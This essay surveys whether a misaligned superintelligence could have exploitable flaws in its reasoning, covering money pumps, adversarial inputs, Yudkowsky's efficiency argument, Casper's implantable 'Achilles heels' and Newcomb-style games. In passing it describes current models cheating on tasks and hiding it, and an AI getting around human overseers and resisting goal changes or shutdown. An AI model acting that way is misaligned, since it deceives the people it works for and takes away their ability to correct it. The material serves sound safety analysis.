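# Whether a Misaligned Superintelligence Could Have Exploitable Weaknesses in Its Own Reasoning

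## What counts as an exploitable weakness in reasoning

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost all cognitive work. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Because the definition says "almost all", a superintelligence might still reason badly in some particular area, although researchers who worry about such systems often assume that people could never outwit one. If the system's aims put it at odds with people, a flaw like that could matter a great deal, because people might use it to stop the system or because it might keep the system from becoming so dangerous in the first place.

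### Goals, misalignment and expected utility

A goal here is an outcome that a system steers toward, even if the system has no feelings about the outcome and no written statement of it. In this sense, the chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that a weaker player cannot predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win.

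An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment slightly more broadly, as any propensity of an AI to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Mild cases are already familiar. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the researcher giving current models very difficult tasks, on which they quite commonly cheat and then don't make the cheating clear in the work they submit.

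From here on, "weakness" means a lasting tendency to reason or choose badly, judged by the system's own goals, in some class of situations. The tendency must be lasting because an opponent can't plan around a random error. Misalignment is not itself a weakness, because a system might pursue a terrible goal without making a mistake. Cheating, for example, may be an excellent way to get a high score.

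Judging a choice by the chooser's own goals takes some kind of measure, and the usual one is expected utility. The philosopher Adam Bales introduces it with a small bet. A fair coin pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weight each payoff by its chance and add:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3

So the bet has an expected value of £3. Money is only a stand-in, though. Suppose the £4 is somebody's bus fare home on a freezing night, so that losing it is as bad for them as losing £16 would normally be. The sum becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−16) = −3, and they do well to refuse. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the general formula:

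EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*ₐ), summed over every state *s* in *S*

Here *a* is an act, *S* is the set of ways the world might be, Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief that the world is in state *s*, and U(*s*ₐ) is how desirable the agent finds the result of doing *a* in that state. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the act with the highest total. It need not do the arithmetic, because Bales asks only whether an AI would behave *as if* it did. He uses "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another.

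When an agent's mind is unfamiliar, a choice that looks foolish from outside may be sensible given what the agent wants, so it is not necessarily evidence of a flaw in its reasoning.

### Ignorance and error

Even a superintelligence would get many things wrong out of ignorance, which is different from a flaw in its reasoning. For example, it would probably not know how many hydrogen atoms there are in a given star. This example comes from *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment.

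There are some things no mind can know. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* using chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. No instrument measures perfectly, and quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale even with the best instruments. In a chaotic system, that uncertainty eventually grows large enough to make the forecast useless. Intelligence and better measurement help, but large improvements extend the forecast only modestly. Suppose errors double every five days, as an early model of the atmosphere found in 1966. Halving the initial error then extends the useful forecast by five days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times better extends it by only about fifty days, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings.

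In practice, it is hard to tell where unavoidable ignorance begins. Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, on dates throughout 2020. For each date, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions until the forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The average error at ten days fell by 86% compared with forecasts from the standard starting data, and some skill lasted to about 33 days.

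Finding the adjustments required knowing the later weather, so nobody can yet do this for next month. The adjusted starting conditions also helped much less in a second model, Pangu-Weather, where they cut the error by 21% at best, so part of the gain presumably came from cancelling GraphCast's own faults. Chaos still limits forecasts, but some of what looked like a natural limit seems to have been error in the data and the models, which a better reasoner might reduce.

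For an opponent, the difference is a practical one. Ignorance that no mind can remedy is ignorance the opponent shares, so there is nothing to bet on. Error is another matter if somebody can predict which way it will go. Anyone who knew that a superintelligence always overestimates the number of atoms in a star by 10% could win money from it all day. (Arbital's own view is that people should never expect to be in that position, because whatever reasoning revealed the 10% to them would be available to the machine as well.)

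### Inconsistent choices

The classic weakness in decision theory is inconsistent preferences. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives a well-known example, adapted from one by AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It will pay $50 for a taxi to the city it prefers to its current one.

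An agent with circular preferences can lose money without anyone lying to it or forcing it to do anything. Suppose it prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will happily pay $50 for a taxi to a city it prefers. Starting in Berkeley, it pays to go to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley. It is now where it began but $150 poorer, and it may well make the same trip again.

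A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it with a sure loss. An agent is coherent if its beliefs and preferences are consistent enough that no money pump works on it. The taxi passenger is not coherent. It also cannot be maximising expected utility over the three cities, because its preferences would require U(San Francisco) > U(Berkeley), U(San Jose) > U(San Francisco) and U(Berkeley) > U(San Jose), which together imply that U(Berkeley) is greater than itself.

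Less obvious inconsistencies can also cost money. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Many also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Each choice sounds reasonable, but the second pair of gambles is the first pair with every chance of winning cut to a tenth, so no single set of utilities can produce both choices. Arbital turns this into a money pump. Someone with both preferences who is offered the 10% chance of $1 million will pay a cent to switch to the 9% chance of $5 million. The gamble is then settled in two stages, and the first gives them a one-in-ten chance of staying in the game. If they stay in, they face a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and they pay another cent to switch back.

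The simplest defense of the taxi passenger is to deny that there is a problem. *Consistencies as meta preferences*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that it makes perfect sense for someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose to travel in circles for years. This person wants to be in each city at the right time, which is not a circular preference. An outsider who mistook the commuter for a money pump would be wrong about the goal, as in the bus fare example.

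An agent with foresight may also escape by seeing all three rides coming and refusing the first. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, describes this as a common response to money-pump arguments and constructs a modified pump to get around it. Philosophers already had a pump that worked on agents who plan backwards from the final trade, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz thought it relied on an implausible assumption about how such agents reason, so they designed a new one in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a money-pump argument as one that shows an otherwise rational agent paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face.

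The agent might instead notice the missing $150 and change itself. Self-modification includes altering its own code, training or weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), as well as building a successor to act for it. In Bales's example of building a successor, an AI changes the algorithms or data used to train AI systems, and the new training process produces the successor.

### Blind spots to hostile inputs

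An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still fail because it misjudges its situation. A blind spot is a class of inputs or facts that a capable system persistently misjudges or cannot represent. A system may encounter such an input by accident, as when it meets a situation unlike anything in its training. An adversary, which in machine learning usually means an input that someone has built specifically to make a system fail, is more worrying. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, notes that such attacks have worked on systems that classify images, process language and learn by trial and error, and that humans can also be vulnerable to them.

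To exploit a blind spot, an attacker looks for an input that triggers the failure, ideally by testing on a copy of the system where failed attempts have no consequences, and saves it for a critical moment. The target then acts consistently and as well as it can, but on a false belief, so the attack can work even if nothing is wrong with the target's preferences.

Whether a superintelligence would have such blind spots is an open question. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, allows for both possibilities. A system that can repeatedly improve itself might fix the fault. But even superintelligent systems might never be able to become robust to hostile inputs, in which case they might constantly exploit one another or settle into something like mutually assured destruction.

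### A missing competence

The remaining kind of weakness is inability. Current AI has very uneven skills. According to AAP's February 2026 press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. A superintelligence would have far fewer gaps, though the definition allows a few. The most interesting possible gap is in designing AI itself.

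That gap is closing in today's systems but has not closed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining how far AI speeds up research at the AI company Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's findings that the models' benchmark performance had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI perhaps accounted for 80% of the acceleration. But AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders will struggle to check the details.

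People can exploit an inability by planning around it, though they can't pump money out of it or trigger it with a specially crafted image. A misaligned system that could not design AI would have trouble repairing its other flaws or building a successor. It would need human engineers or another AI to do the work, and they could refuse, bargain or tamper with the result. An inability gives this kind of leverage only if somebody else has the ability, so an opponent gains nothing from a machine's failure to forecast the weather a year ahead, which nobody else can do either.

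### Weaknesses that nobody can use

A weakness is exploitable if another party can predict it and use it against the system. Many weaknesses would not qualify. According to Bales, exploiting a flaw in practice requires someone who knows about it, wants to take advantage of it and is able to do so. An AI's circular preferences about a rare mineral are no use to a person who has none of the mineral to trade. The taxi passenger is equally safe in a region where no driver has learned of its odd preferences. It could still lose money through bad luck, if ordinary events happened to present the choices in the wrong order, but an enemy would find that hard to rely on.

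Some inconsistencies may also be too trivial to exploit. An agent might rank three shades of grey in a circle but refuse to give up a cent, or a second of its time, to get one shade instead of another. An opponent would then gain nothing from the inconsistency. Arbital concedes that an advanced agent might keep predictable quirks of this sort, because they matter too little to justify spending even a little computing power on removing them.

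Unlike a person, an AI has source code, and Bales points out that an adversary who obtained it might find the AI much easier to exploit. The adversary could test a stolen copy in private as many times as they liked. Even an agent with perfectly consistent preferences could lose to a fraudster who supplies false information, an investor who understands the market better, or a powerful state that makes threats. Not all of these losses involve bad reasoning, since giving in to a credible threat may be the best choice available.

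### The views in dispute

There are four main views on whether a misaligned superintelligence would have weaknesses that matter. The first is that people could not find a usable weakness, because a superintelligence would be "efficient", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for making no error that a given observer could systematically predict. The second is Casper's argument that even a superintelligence could have lasting weaknesses, or "Achilles heels", that stay hidden in ordinary situations. The third is that a misaligned AI would be too flawed to become superintelligent, and the fourth is that it could become formidable and still fail at designing AI. The disagreements are about what kinds of mind are possible, whether greater capability removes flaws, whether a reasoner can see its own flaws, whether flaws survive self-modification, and whether people could find and use a flaw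 in time.

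## The view that people could not find a usable weakness

Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would sometimes be wrong, but he doubts that people could predict where it would go wrong or in which direction. He argues that if a person can foresee a mistake, a sufficiently advanced AI could foresee it too and would avoid it, leaving an opponent with no predictable mistake to exploit.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

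Yudkowsky calls this efficiency, and on Arbital he defines it relative to an observer and a domain. An agent is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict which way its estimates will be off. It is instrumentally efficient if the observer can't think of a strategy that would do better by the agent's own preferences. An agent that meets both conditions relative to all of humanity, in every domain, is simply "efficient".

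The epistemic half is easy to put in symbols. Let *X* be the true value of some quantity, *A* the agent's estimate of it, and *H* everything the observer knows. The agent is epistemically efficient if

E(*A* − *X* | *H*) = 0

The actual error, *A* − *X*, may be enormous. The condition is only that the observer's best guess about the error is zero.

Yudkowsky compares out-guessing an efficient AI to predicting the stock market. The share prices of large American companies are sometimes badly wrong and later correct sharply, but nobody can reliably predict those corrections, or any 10% move over a month. He suggests treating anyone who claims to out-guess such an AI with at least as much suspicion as an economist would have for an uncle who boasts about making a fortune on General Motors stock.

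A strong chess program illustrates instrumental efficiency. When it makes a move that looks odd to a casual player, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks, not that the program blundered or has a goal other than winning. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If we can think of a plan Y that would make more paperclips than plan X, we should expect the AI not to follow X. If it follows X anyway, we probably missed a flaw in Y or an advantage of X. We can't be confident that it will choose Y either, since it may have found something better than both.

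Yudkowsky admits that the comparisons to markets and chess programs are both imperfect. A market sets prices but doesn't choose between plans, and nobody knows how to get a good nuclear reactor design by spending $100 million on a market. A market might also lack the consistency expected of an agent. One character in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* argues that a stronger kind of efficiency, always taking a sure gain, is rare and disappears as soon as agents are combined, though the other character disputes the conclusion. A chess program can be efficient relative to a casual player but not relative to a grandmaster who has hours to study the position. Outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe, Yudkowsky's page gives no example of an agent that is instrumentally efficient relative to everyone.

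Share prices are hard to beat because traders who spot an error make money by betting against it, and their bets move the price. Where nobody can profit by fixing a mistake, it may last for years. Yudkowsky's example is a company whose shares jump when it finally fires its chief executive. Plenty of investors knew about the problem, but they had no way to make money by correcting it. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes the same distinction between efficient share prices and inefficient companies. Efficiency seems to come from a process that finds and corrects errors, which size or power alone doesn't provide. So Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that such a process would operate on an AI's mind.

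### Where the pressure would come from

Yudkowsky and Bagiński, in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, argue that an AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will probably have gone through strong and general optimization. Optimization here means searching among possible designs or behaviours for those that score better, as when engineers train a neural network. The practical ways of building a powerful mind tend to involve a lot of it, so the agent may be highly optimized before it ever runs. If it isn't, it can be expected to optimize itself, as Omohundro also predicted of self-improving systems. Anyone who wants a powerful agent that is not highly optimized therefore has to build it without much optimization and also stop it from improving itself. Yudkowsky and Bagiński think the second would be harder.

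Optimization is supposed to remove inconsistent choices because they waste resources. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the example of a passenger whose inconsistent preferences lead them to take taxis in a circle around the San Francisco Bay, losing $150. Even if the passenger knows no decision theory and never notices the loss, a training process that rewards having money will make the rides less frequent, and programmers won't want to pay for them. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* adds competition as another pressure, since coherent agents may have some advantage over incoherent ones.

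Competition may select only weakly against flaws, though. A toy model by the alignment researcher Christiano (2015) has two AI projects whose productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of about two. A project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time. The handicap matters more if luck evens out over a long contest or if there are many rivals, but a modest flaw could easily survive a short race between two projects.

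No agent with limited computing power can remove every inconsistency from its reasoning. Suppose A is a theorem and B is a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove it. An agent might give A a probability of 40%, but give 60% when asked for the probability that A and B are both true, because the mention of B suggested a proof. Two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone, so these answers are inconsistent. Yudkowsky gives a case like this (the percentages here are illustrative) and accepts that even an advanced agent might make this kind of mistake.

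He answers that people have limited computing power too. If an error is simple enough for a person to predict in advance, predicting it must take little computation by a superintelligence's standards. If the error also does enough damage for a person to care about, it is worth fixing. The remaining errors either take too much computation for people to predict or do too little damage to matter. He therefore claims only that sufficiently optimized agents *appear* coherent to humans, not that they are coherent.

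This argument works well for errors that a person can work out by thinking, but less well for errors that someone has to find by searching. A six-digit safe combination is trivial to use once you know it, but may take up to a million tries to discover. Similarly, if engineers spent a year using a data centre to find an input that fools a copy of the AI, anyone they told could predict the failure without repeating the search. The AI could probably run the same search, but it would have to think of doing so and consider it worth the resources, and there might be a great many possible weaknesses to search for.

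### What "appear coherent" means

The word "coherent" is also a problem. The coherence theorems concern an agent's preferences among hypothetical gambles at a single moment, but Yudkowsky's claim concerns what people would see an agent do over time. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) argues that there is no good way to get from the first to the second.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is an entire history of the universe, any behaviour is coherent, because some utility function assigns the highest value to exactly those histories in which the agent did what it did. The taxi passenger, for example, may prefer histories with many taxi rides. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had already made a similar objection to Yudkowsky.

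If an outcome is instead the state of the world at one instant, the definition rules out perfectly sensible goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No single instant contains enough information to settle whether she succeeded, since records get lost or falsified. And strictly speaking, the taxi passenger never returns to the state it started in. It is older, it has new memories and perhaps a sunburn, so even here its choices don't prove that it is inconsistent. The essay ends by recommending that people give up on formal coherence as a way to predict behaviour. (Its author later lost confidence in the two definitions but stood by the broad thrust.)

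This argument seriously weakens the idea that power alone tells us how an AI will behave. Bales separately doubts whether the risk of exploitation would make an AI maximise expected utility. The argument does less to weaken the claim that people couldn't exploit the AI. Unless the passenger has a reason for its rides, as the Berkeley commuter did, the $150 is a loss under any sensible description of the outcomes.

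### A proof by contradiction

A comment under the Arbital page on efficiency compresses the whole view into a few lines. Assume that an AI will never knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about. Assume also that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting whatever error remains in its own predictions. Now suppose that humans can predict an error in one of its answers. The superintelligence, being better at this, can predict the error as well. But then it would have corrected the error already, so there was no such error to predict. (The comment actually finishes by concluding that a superintelligence "cannot be efficient at any task", which must be a slip.)

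Under ideal conditions the idea is correct, and the mathematics is short. Let *G* be everything the agent knows, and suppose that its estimate is the best one possible given that knowledge, so *A* = E(*X* | *G*). If *G* includes everything the observer knows, then

E(*A* − *X* | *H*) = E( E(*A* − *X* | *G*) | *H* ) = E(0 | *H*) = 0

An ideal reasoner that knows everything you know is epistemically efficient relative to you. But an AI might not know everything you know, or might not reason perfectly from it. For example, it may not know about a flaw that an engineer secretly planted, and even if it has read every relevant fact, it might fail to put the facts together.

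The assumption that an AI would correct any bias it knew about is reasonable for ordinary estimates. Someone who learns that their bathroom scale reads two kilograms heavy can subtract two. But knowing about a flaw doesn't always give you control over it. People often keep bad habits they know they have. An AI might describe its own flaw accurately when it has time to reflect and still make the error when it has to answer quickly. Fixing the flaw might also do the AI more harm than leaving it alone.

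The other assumption depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* defines a superintelligence as strictly better than every human at every cognitive problem, which includes predicting its own errors. This definition makes the assumption true, but it does so by ruling out, at the start of the proof, any problem on which a human could do better. If a superintelligence only has to outperform people at *almost* all cognitive work, predicting its own errors in some area could be one of the exceptions.

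A superintelligence that is better than people at foreseeing its own errors could still miss one that a person would foresee. A proofreader who catches 99 typos out of 100 is better than one who catches 80, but the weaker proofreader may catch the one that the stronger one missed. The contradiction follows only if the superintelligence can foresee every error that any human could foresee.

An agent can know that it has errors without knowing where they are. In what philosophers call the preface paradox, an author stands by every statement in a book but apologises in the preface for the mistakes that must remain. If the book contains 1,000 independent claims and the author is 99.9% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The book therefore probably contains a mistake, but the calculation doesn't show which claim is wrong.

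An AI could be in the same position, having corrected every bias it could locate but still confident that others existed. An opponent who shared only that general suspicion would gain nothing from it, but one who had found the particular mistake might be able to exploit it. The AI could still protect itself by checking its work most carefully where an error would do the most damage, or by turning down a bet that looks too generous because the person offering it probably knows something the AI doesn't.

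### The flat-Earth argument

*Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities* uses as its main example an attempt to build a smart AI that believes the Earth is flat. The page is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Giving the AI that belief may not be difficult while it is still weak. Its makers could train it on texts in which only flat-Earthers discuss the planet's shape, and it might sincerely agree with them.

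A false belief about the Earth's shape becomes hard to maintain as the AI gets better at prediction, because that shape affects so many other things. Ships look different as they near the horizon, and Eratosthenes calculated the Earth's circumference in antiquity using shadows and trigonometry. To protect the false belief, the makers would have to keep the AI away from shadows, tides, hurricanes and trigonometry, which would cripple it.

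The argument is really about how capable minds form beliefs. They don't keep a giant table of separate facts in which someone could change one entry and leave the rest alone. They notice when things don't add up, think of explanations and test them, and a scientist who forgot that the Earth is round would soon rediscover it by these means. A tiny anomaly in the orbit of Mercury helped Einstein to see that Newton's theory was wrong, and a flat Earth would leave far larger anomalies than that. Even if a surgeon altered the exact neurons that represent the conclusion, a smart patient might notice that something kept stopping them from reaching it. If they also knew how to build minds, they could build one without the obstruction. (A deliberate obstruction of this kind in an AI would be an epistemic exclusion, a built-in limit that stops it from modelling some part of reality.)

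This argument is convincing for beliefs that have many consequences. A false belief about an obscure medieval monk's middle name could last forever because little depends on it, but for the same reason it would be useless to an enemy. Yudkowsky's side has more trouble with beliefs that almost never matter and then matter enormously, such as a belief about how to respond to one particular message, because the AI would ordinarily have little chance to discover that it was wrong.

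If Anyone Builds It extends the argument from predicting the world to steering it. An AI that finds a clever way to cut the middleman out of a delivery network is using general skills, such as spotting obstacles and getting around them. Those skills work just as well when the obstacle is a human overseer. Its makers might train it to avoid anything they would disapprove of, but such actions are often effective ways to achieve a goal, and a smart enough AI will eventually make use of that. An AI that lets people change its goals also gets worse at achieving its current ones, so its willingness to allow such changes should be hard to maintain.

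The argument is weaker when extended from false beliefs to aversions. An aversion to deceiving people doesn't conflict with anything the AI observes, the way a flat-Earth belief does. An AI could know that deception would work and still not want to deceive anyone. If the aversion is one of its goals, acting on it isn't a failure to achieve its goals, so the aversion isn't a weakness in the sense used here. The argument works best when the aversion is only a shallow habit that conflicts with the system's real goals.

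### Exceptions, and a probability of 75%

On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a mind with excellent judgement and one absurd belief is possible in principle, and that a far-future civilization with a deep understanding of minds could presumably build one. They doubt that it could be done with anything like present tools. Yudkowsky goes further on Arbital, where he thinks there is a high probability that *some* highly optimized or reflectively stable designs would look systematically inconsistent to humans, because the range of possible minds is so large. A reflectively stable trait is one that a system would keep if it could examine and rewrite itself. Yudkowsky's main claim is about which minds to expect by default.

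He also allows that something better than probability theory and decision theory may exist, since humans haven't been around long enough to rule it out. An AI that used it might look incoherent by our standards. People could exploit this only if they knew what the better method was and it led the AI into something as wasteful as the taxi loop. The AI may also keep harmless quirks, such as a circular ranking of three greys.

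A training process that produces a very capable agent but reliably overlooks one kind of inconsistency would be more useful to an opponent. Yudkowsky calls this a loophole in his argument, but says the agent must also be content to leave the inconsistency alone, or it will remove it. He thinks it might be possible, though difficult, to build an incoherent AI if that somehow helped with safety. He also advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced AIs turned out not to be coherent.

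The exception he describes in most detail is the known-algorithm case. Engineers run algorithms that people already have on a huge amount of computing power, and somehow prevent the resulting intelligence from modifying itself or building other agents. That blocks both routes to being highly optimized. It's not entirely clear what qualifies, since the known algorithms that find the shortest path on a map are already highly optimized in an ordinary sense. Today's language models don't seem to fit, because although their training methods are known, training is a massive search, and nobody fully understands what it produces.

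In an online discussion of *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, a commenter reported that Yudkowsky's page explicitly gave a 75% probability that relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized. The number does not appear in the version Yudkowsky and Bagiński last updated in November 2025, in a version by Yudkowsky and alexei dated December 2015, or in the copy on an Arbital mirror.

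The 75% figure may well still be genuine. Arbital let users vote on probabilities, and when Christiano called a 99% vote on a different claim "clearly crazy", Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said 99% lightly. The page on optimization also opens with the words "The probability that", as though a number once went with it. If Yudkowsky did say 75%, he left a 25% chance that a powerful AI would escape the pressures his argument depends on. His argument also requires those pressures to remove every flaw that people could predict. Someone who was 75% sure of the first step, and 90% sure of the second if the first held, would be about 68% sure of both.

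### Dangerous without being efficient

In the comments on the Arbital efficiency page, Christiano objects that efficiency is the wrong threshold. Being efficient relative to humans means roughly being smarter than them in every way, whereas people who worry about AI usually have in mind systems that are smarter in some ways. He doesn't think the safety problem or the system's economic value changes in kind when the last human advantage disappears, although it does become harder for humans to do anything useful. He even thinks that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, and as a first step he prefers to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

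Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is very plausible given enough raw cognitive power, and that it quickly answers people who predict that a brilliant AI will do something humans can see is stupid. He also wanted a property that separates superintelligences from corporations, which some people consider an equally serious threat. He conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires, but added that an AI that is efficient in no domain is irrelevant, since it couldn't even play superhuman chess.

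That last remark seems to conflict with his own page, where he says that chess programs far better than any human still make moves that an expert might correctly identify as mistakes. A program can win nearly every game without being efficient relative to the best players, which would mean never making an error they can foresee. Superhuman Go programs have lost to amateurs who learned a strategy that beats them.

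Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less about danger than the exchange suggests. According to Arbital, efficiency relative to human civilization is sufficient but not necessary for a range of worrying abilities. An AI could have reason to resist being switched off if it knew it had an off switch and could plan across different areas of life. One that could design proteins and use them to develop molecular nanotechnology might be decisive whatever its other abilities. A comment on the same page notes that Yudkowsky often describes the safety problem as hardest for agents that are not yet efficient, particularly at predicting human behaviour. Such an AI could be a threat to people while still making mistakes they could predict.

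## The view that a superintelligence could keep lasting weaknesses

In a 2020 paper, revised in 2023, Casper argues that even a superintelligence might make predictable and obvious mistakes in certain rare situations. Yudkowsky expects optimization to remove errors that cause an agent large losses. But the weaknesses Casper proposes cause almost no loss until someone deliberately exploits them, so ordinary experience gives the agent little reason to correct them.

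### The Achilles heel hypothesis

Casper names these flaws after the Greek hero who was nearly invulnerable except at one heel. An Achilles heel in this sense has four properties:

- Implantability: designers or a training process can put it into a system.
- Stability: it stays there over time.
- Impairment: it makes the system fail in certain rare situations.
- Subtlety: it does little or no harm in ordinary ones.

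The hypothesis is that highly capable agents, perhaps including superintelligent ones, can have flaws with all four properties. Casper would consider it refuted if someone showed that developers could rarely or never build AI systems that have such flaws and are at or above human level.

The hypothesis that a superintelligence could keep lasting weaknesses is hard to refute. A single superintelligence with one lasting flaw would confirm it, but nobody can try every design, so refuting it would take some general reason why capable minds can't have such flaws. The hypothesis is also only about what is possible, and Yudkowsky already accepts that some highly optimized minds might look systematically inconsistent. The disagreement is about how likely such flaws are in the systems people will actually build, so it matters a lot whether they arise on their own or only if someone works hard to implant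 them.

Such a weakness may also be hard to make subtle. When Casper announced the idea in *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, one reader suggested stopping a hostile AI with "philosophical landmines", puzzles that would keep it computing forever. Another replied that an AI vulnerable to such puzzles would probably run into them on its own, and that AIs the puzzles don't slow down are more worrying.

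The announcement listed eight candidates, and the paper now has nine.

| Habit or belief | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Accepting shutdown or a change of goals | People intervene, and the system gives up what it currently wants |
| Evidential decision theory | An act is a sign of something bad but doesn't cause it |
| Causal decision theory | Somebody has predicted the agent's choice |
| Judging each choice only from the present onward | The agent needed to commit itself earlier |
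| Believing that it lives in a simulation | It behaves as it thinks the simulators want |
| Certain assumptions about its own existence | A bet involves memory loss or several copies of the agent |
| Treating the future as infinite | A reward keeps growing for as long as the agent waits |
| Refusing to guess at unknown quantities | Somebody offers to swap envelopes |
| Certain ways of reasoning about proofs of its own actions | Löb's theorem, a result in logic, yields a misleading proof |

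The envelope case shows how innocent the mistake can look. One of two sealed envelopes holds twice as much money as the other, and both hold at least $8. An agent picks one at random. If its envelope holds *X* dollars, the other must hold either 2*X* or *X*/2. Having no opinion about the likely size of *X*, the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half, so the other envelope seems to be worth

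½ × 2*X* + ½ × *X*/2 = 1.25*X*

That is at least $10, so the agent pays $1 to swap, then pays another $1 to swap back for the same reason. An agent with even a rough idea of how much money people put in envelopes would avoid this, because a large *X* makes it more likely that the agent already holds the bigger envelope. Casper suggests that frequentist statistics textbooks might teach a system not to use such rough estimates, since they avoid assigning probabilities to quantities on a hunch.

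### Newcomb's problem and the predictor game

Causal and evidential decision theory are two accounts of how to choose the best act. They nearly always agree, but Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case in which they don't.

An agent faces two boxes and can take both or only the second. The first holds $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the second box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts Nozick's point that two ways of reasoning about this choice both seem valid but lead to opposite conclusions.

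An evidential reasoner treats its own choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Then the expected winnings are

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

so it takes one box. A causal reasoner points out that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and that nothing it does now can change that. If *q* is its probability that the million is there, one box is worth *q* × 1,000,000, and both are worth *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000. It takes both, whatever *q* is. In the formula for expected utility given earlier, the causal reasoner weights each state by Cr(*s*), its belief before choosing, while the evidential reasoner uses Cr(*s* | *a*), its belief given that it chooses *a*.

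Causal reasoners usually leave with less money here, but they don't lose any of their own. Casper describes another game in which they do. The agent may play or walk away. If it plays, it must pick box A or box B. Beforehand, a predictor with access to the agent's source code puts −$1 (in effect, a bill for a dollar) in the box it expects the agent to pick, and $3 in the other. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the predictor expected A. To a causal reasoner, the boxes are worth

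A: *p* × (−1) + (1 − *p*) × 3 = 3 − 4*p*

B: *p* × 3 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 4*p* − 1

These always add up to $2, so at least one box looks worth $1 or more, and the agent plays. The predictor has predicted its choice, so the agent loses $1. It will then play again, because the calculation hasn't changed. After losing a hundred times in a row, the agent knows that the predictor is very good, but the predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in either formula. An evidential reasoner expects to find −$1 in whichever box it picks, so it declines to play.

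The game comes from *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), where the predictor is more fallible. A seller offers a buyer either of two boxes for $1, after putting $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her prediction is right 75% of the time, so the buyer gets $3 a quarter of the time and loses 25 cents on average. A causal reasoner still expects to gain at least 50 cents from one of the boxes, because it must think at least one of them has a 50% chance or better of containing money. After paying, it agrees with the seller that the box it bought is probably empty.

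In a further version, the buyer is certain to lose money. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday if it gets the chance, and on Monday it sees that purchase as an outsider would, as a bet that loses 25 cents on average. So it pays the 20 cents, although it could have kept its money by refusing both offers.

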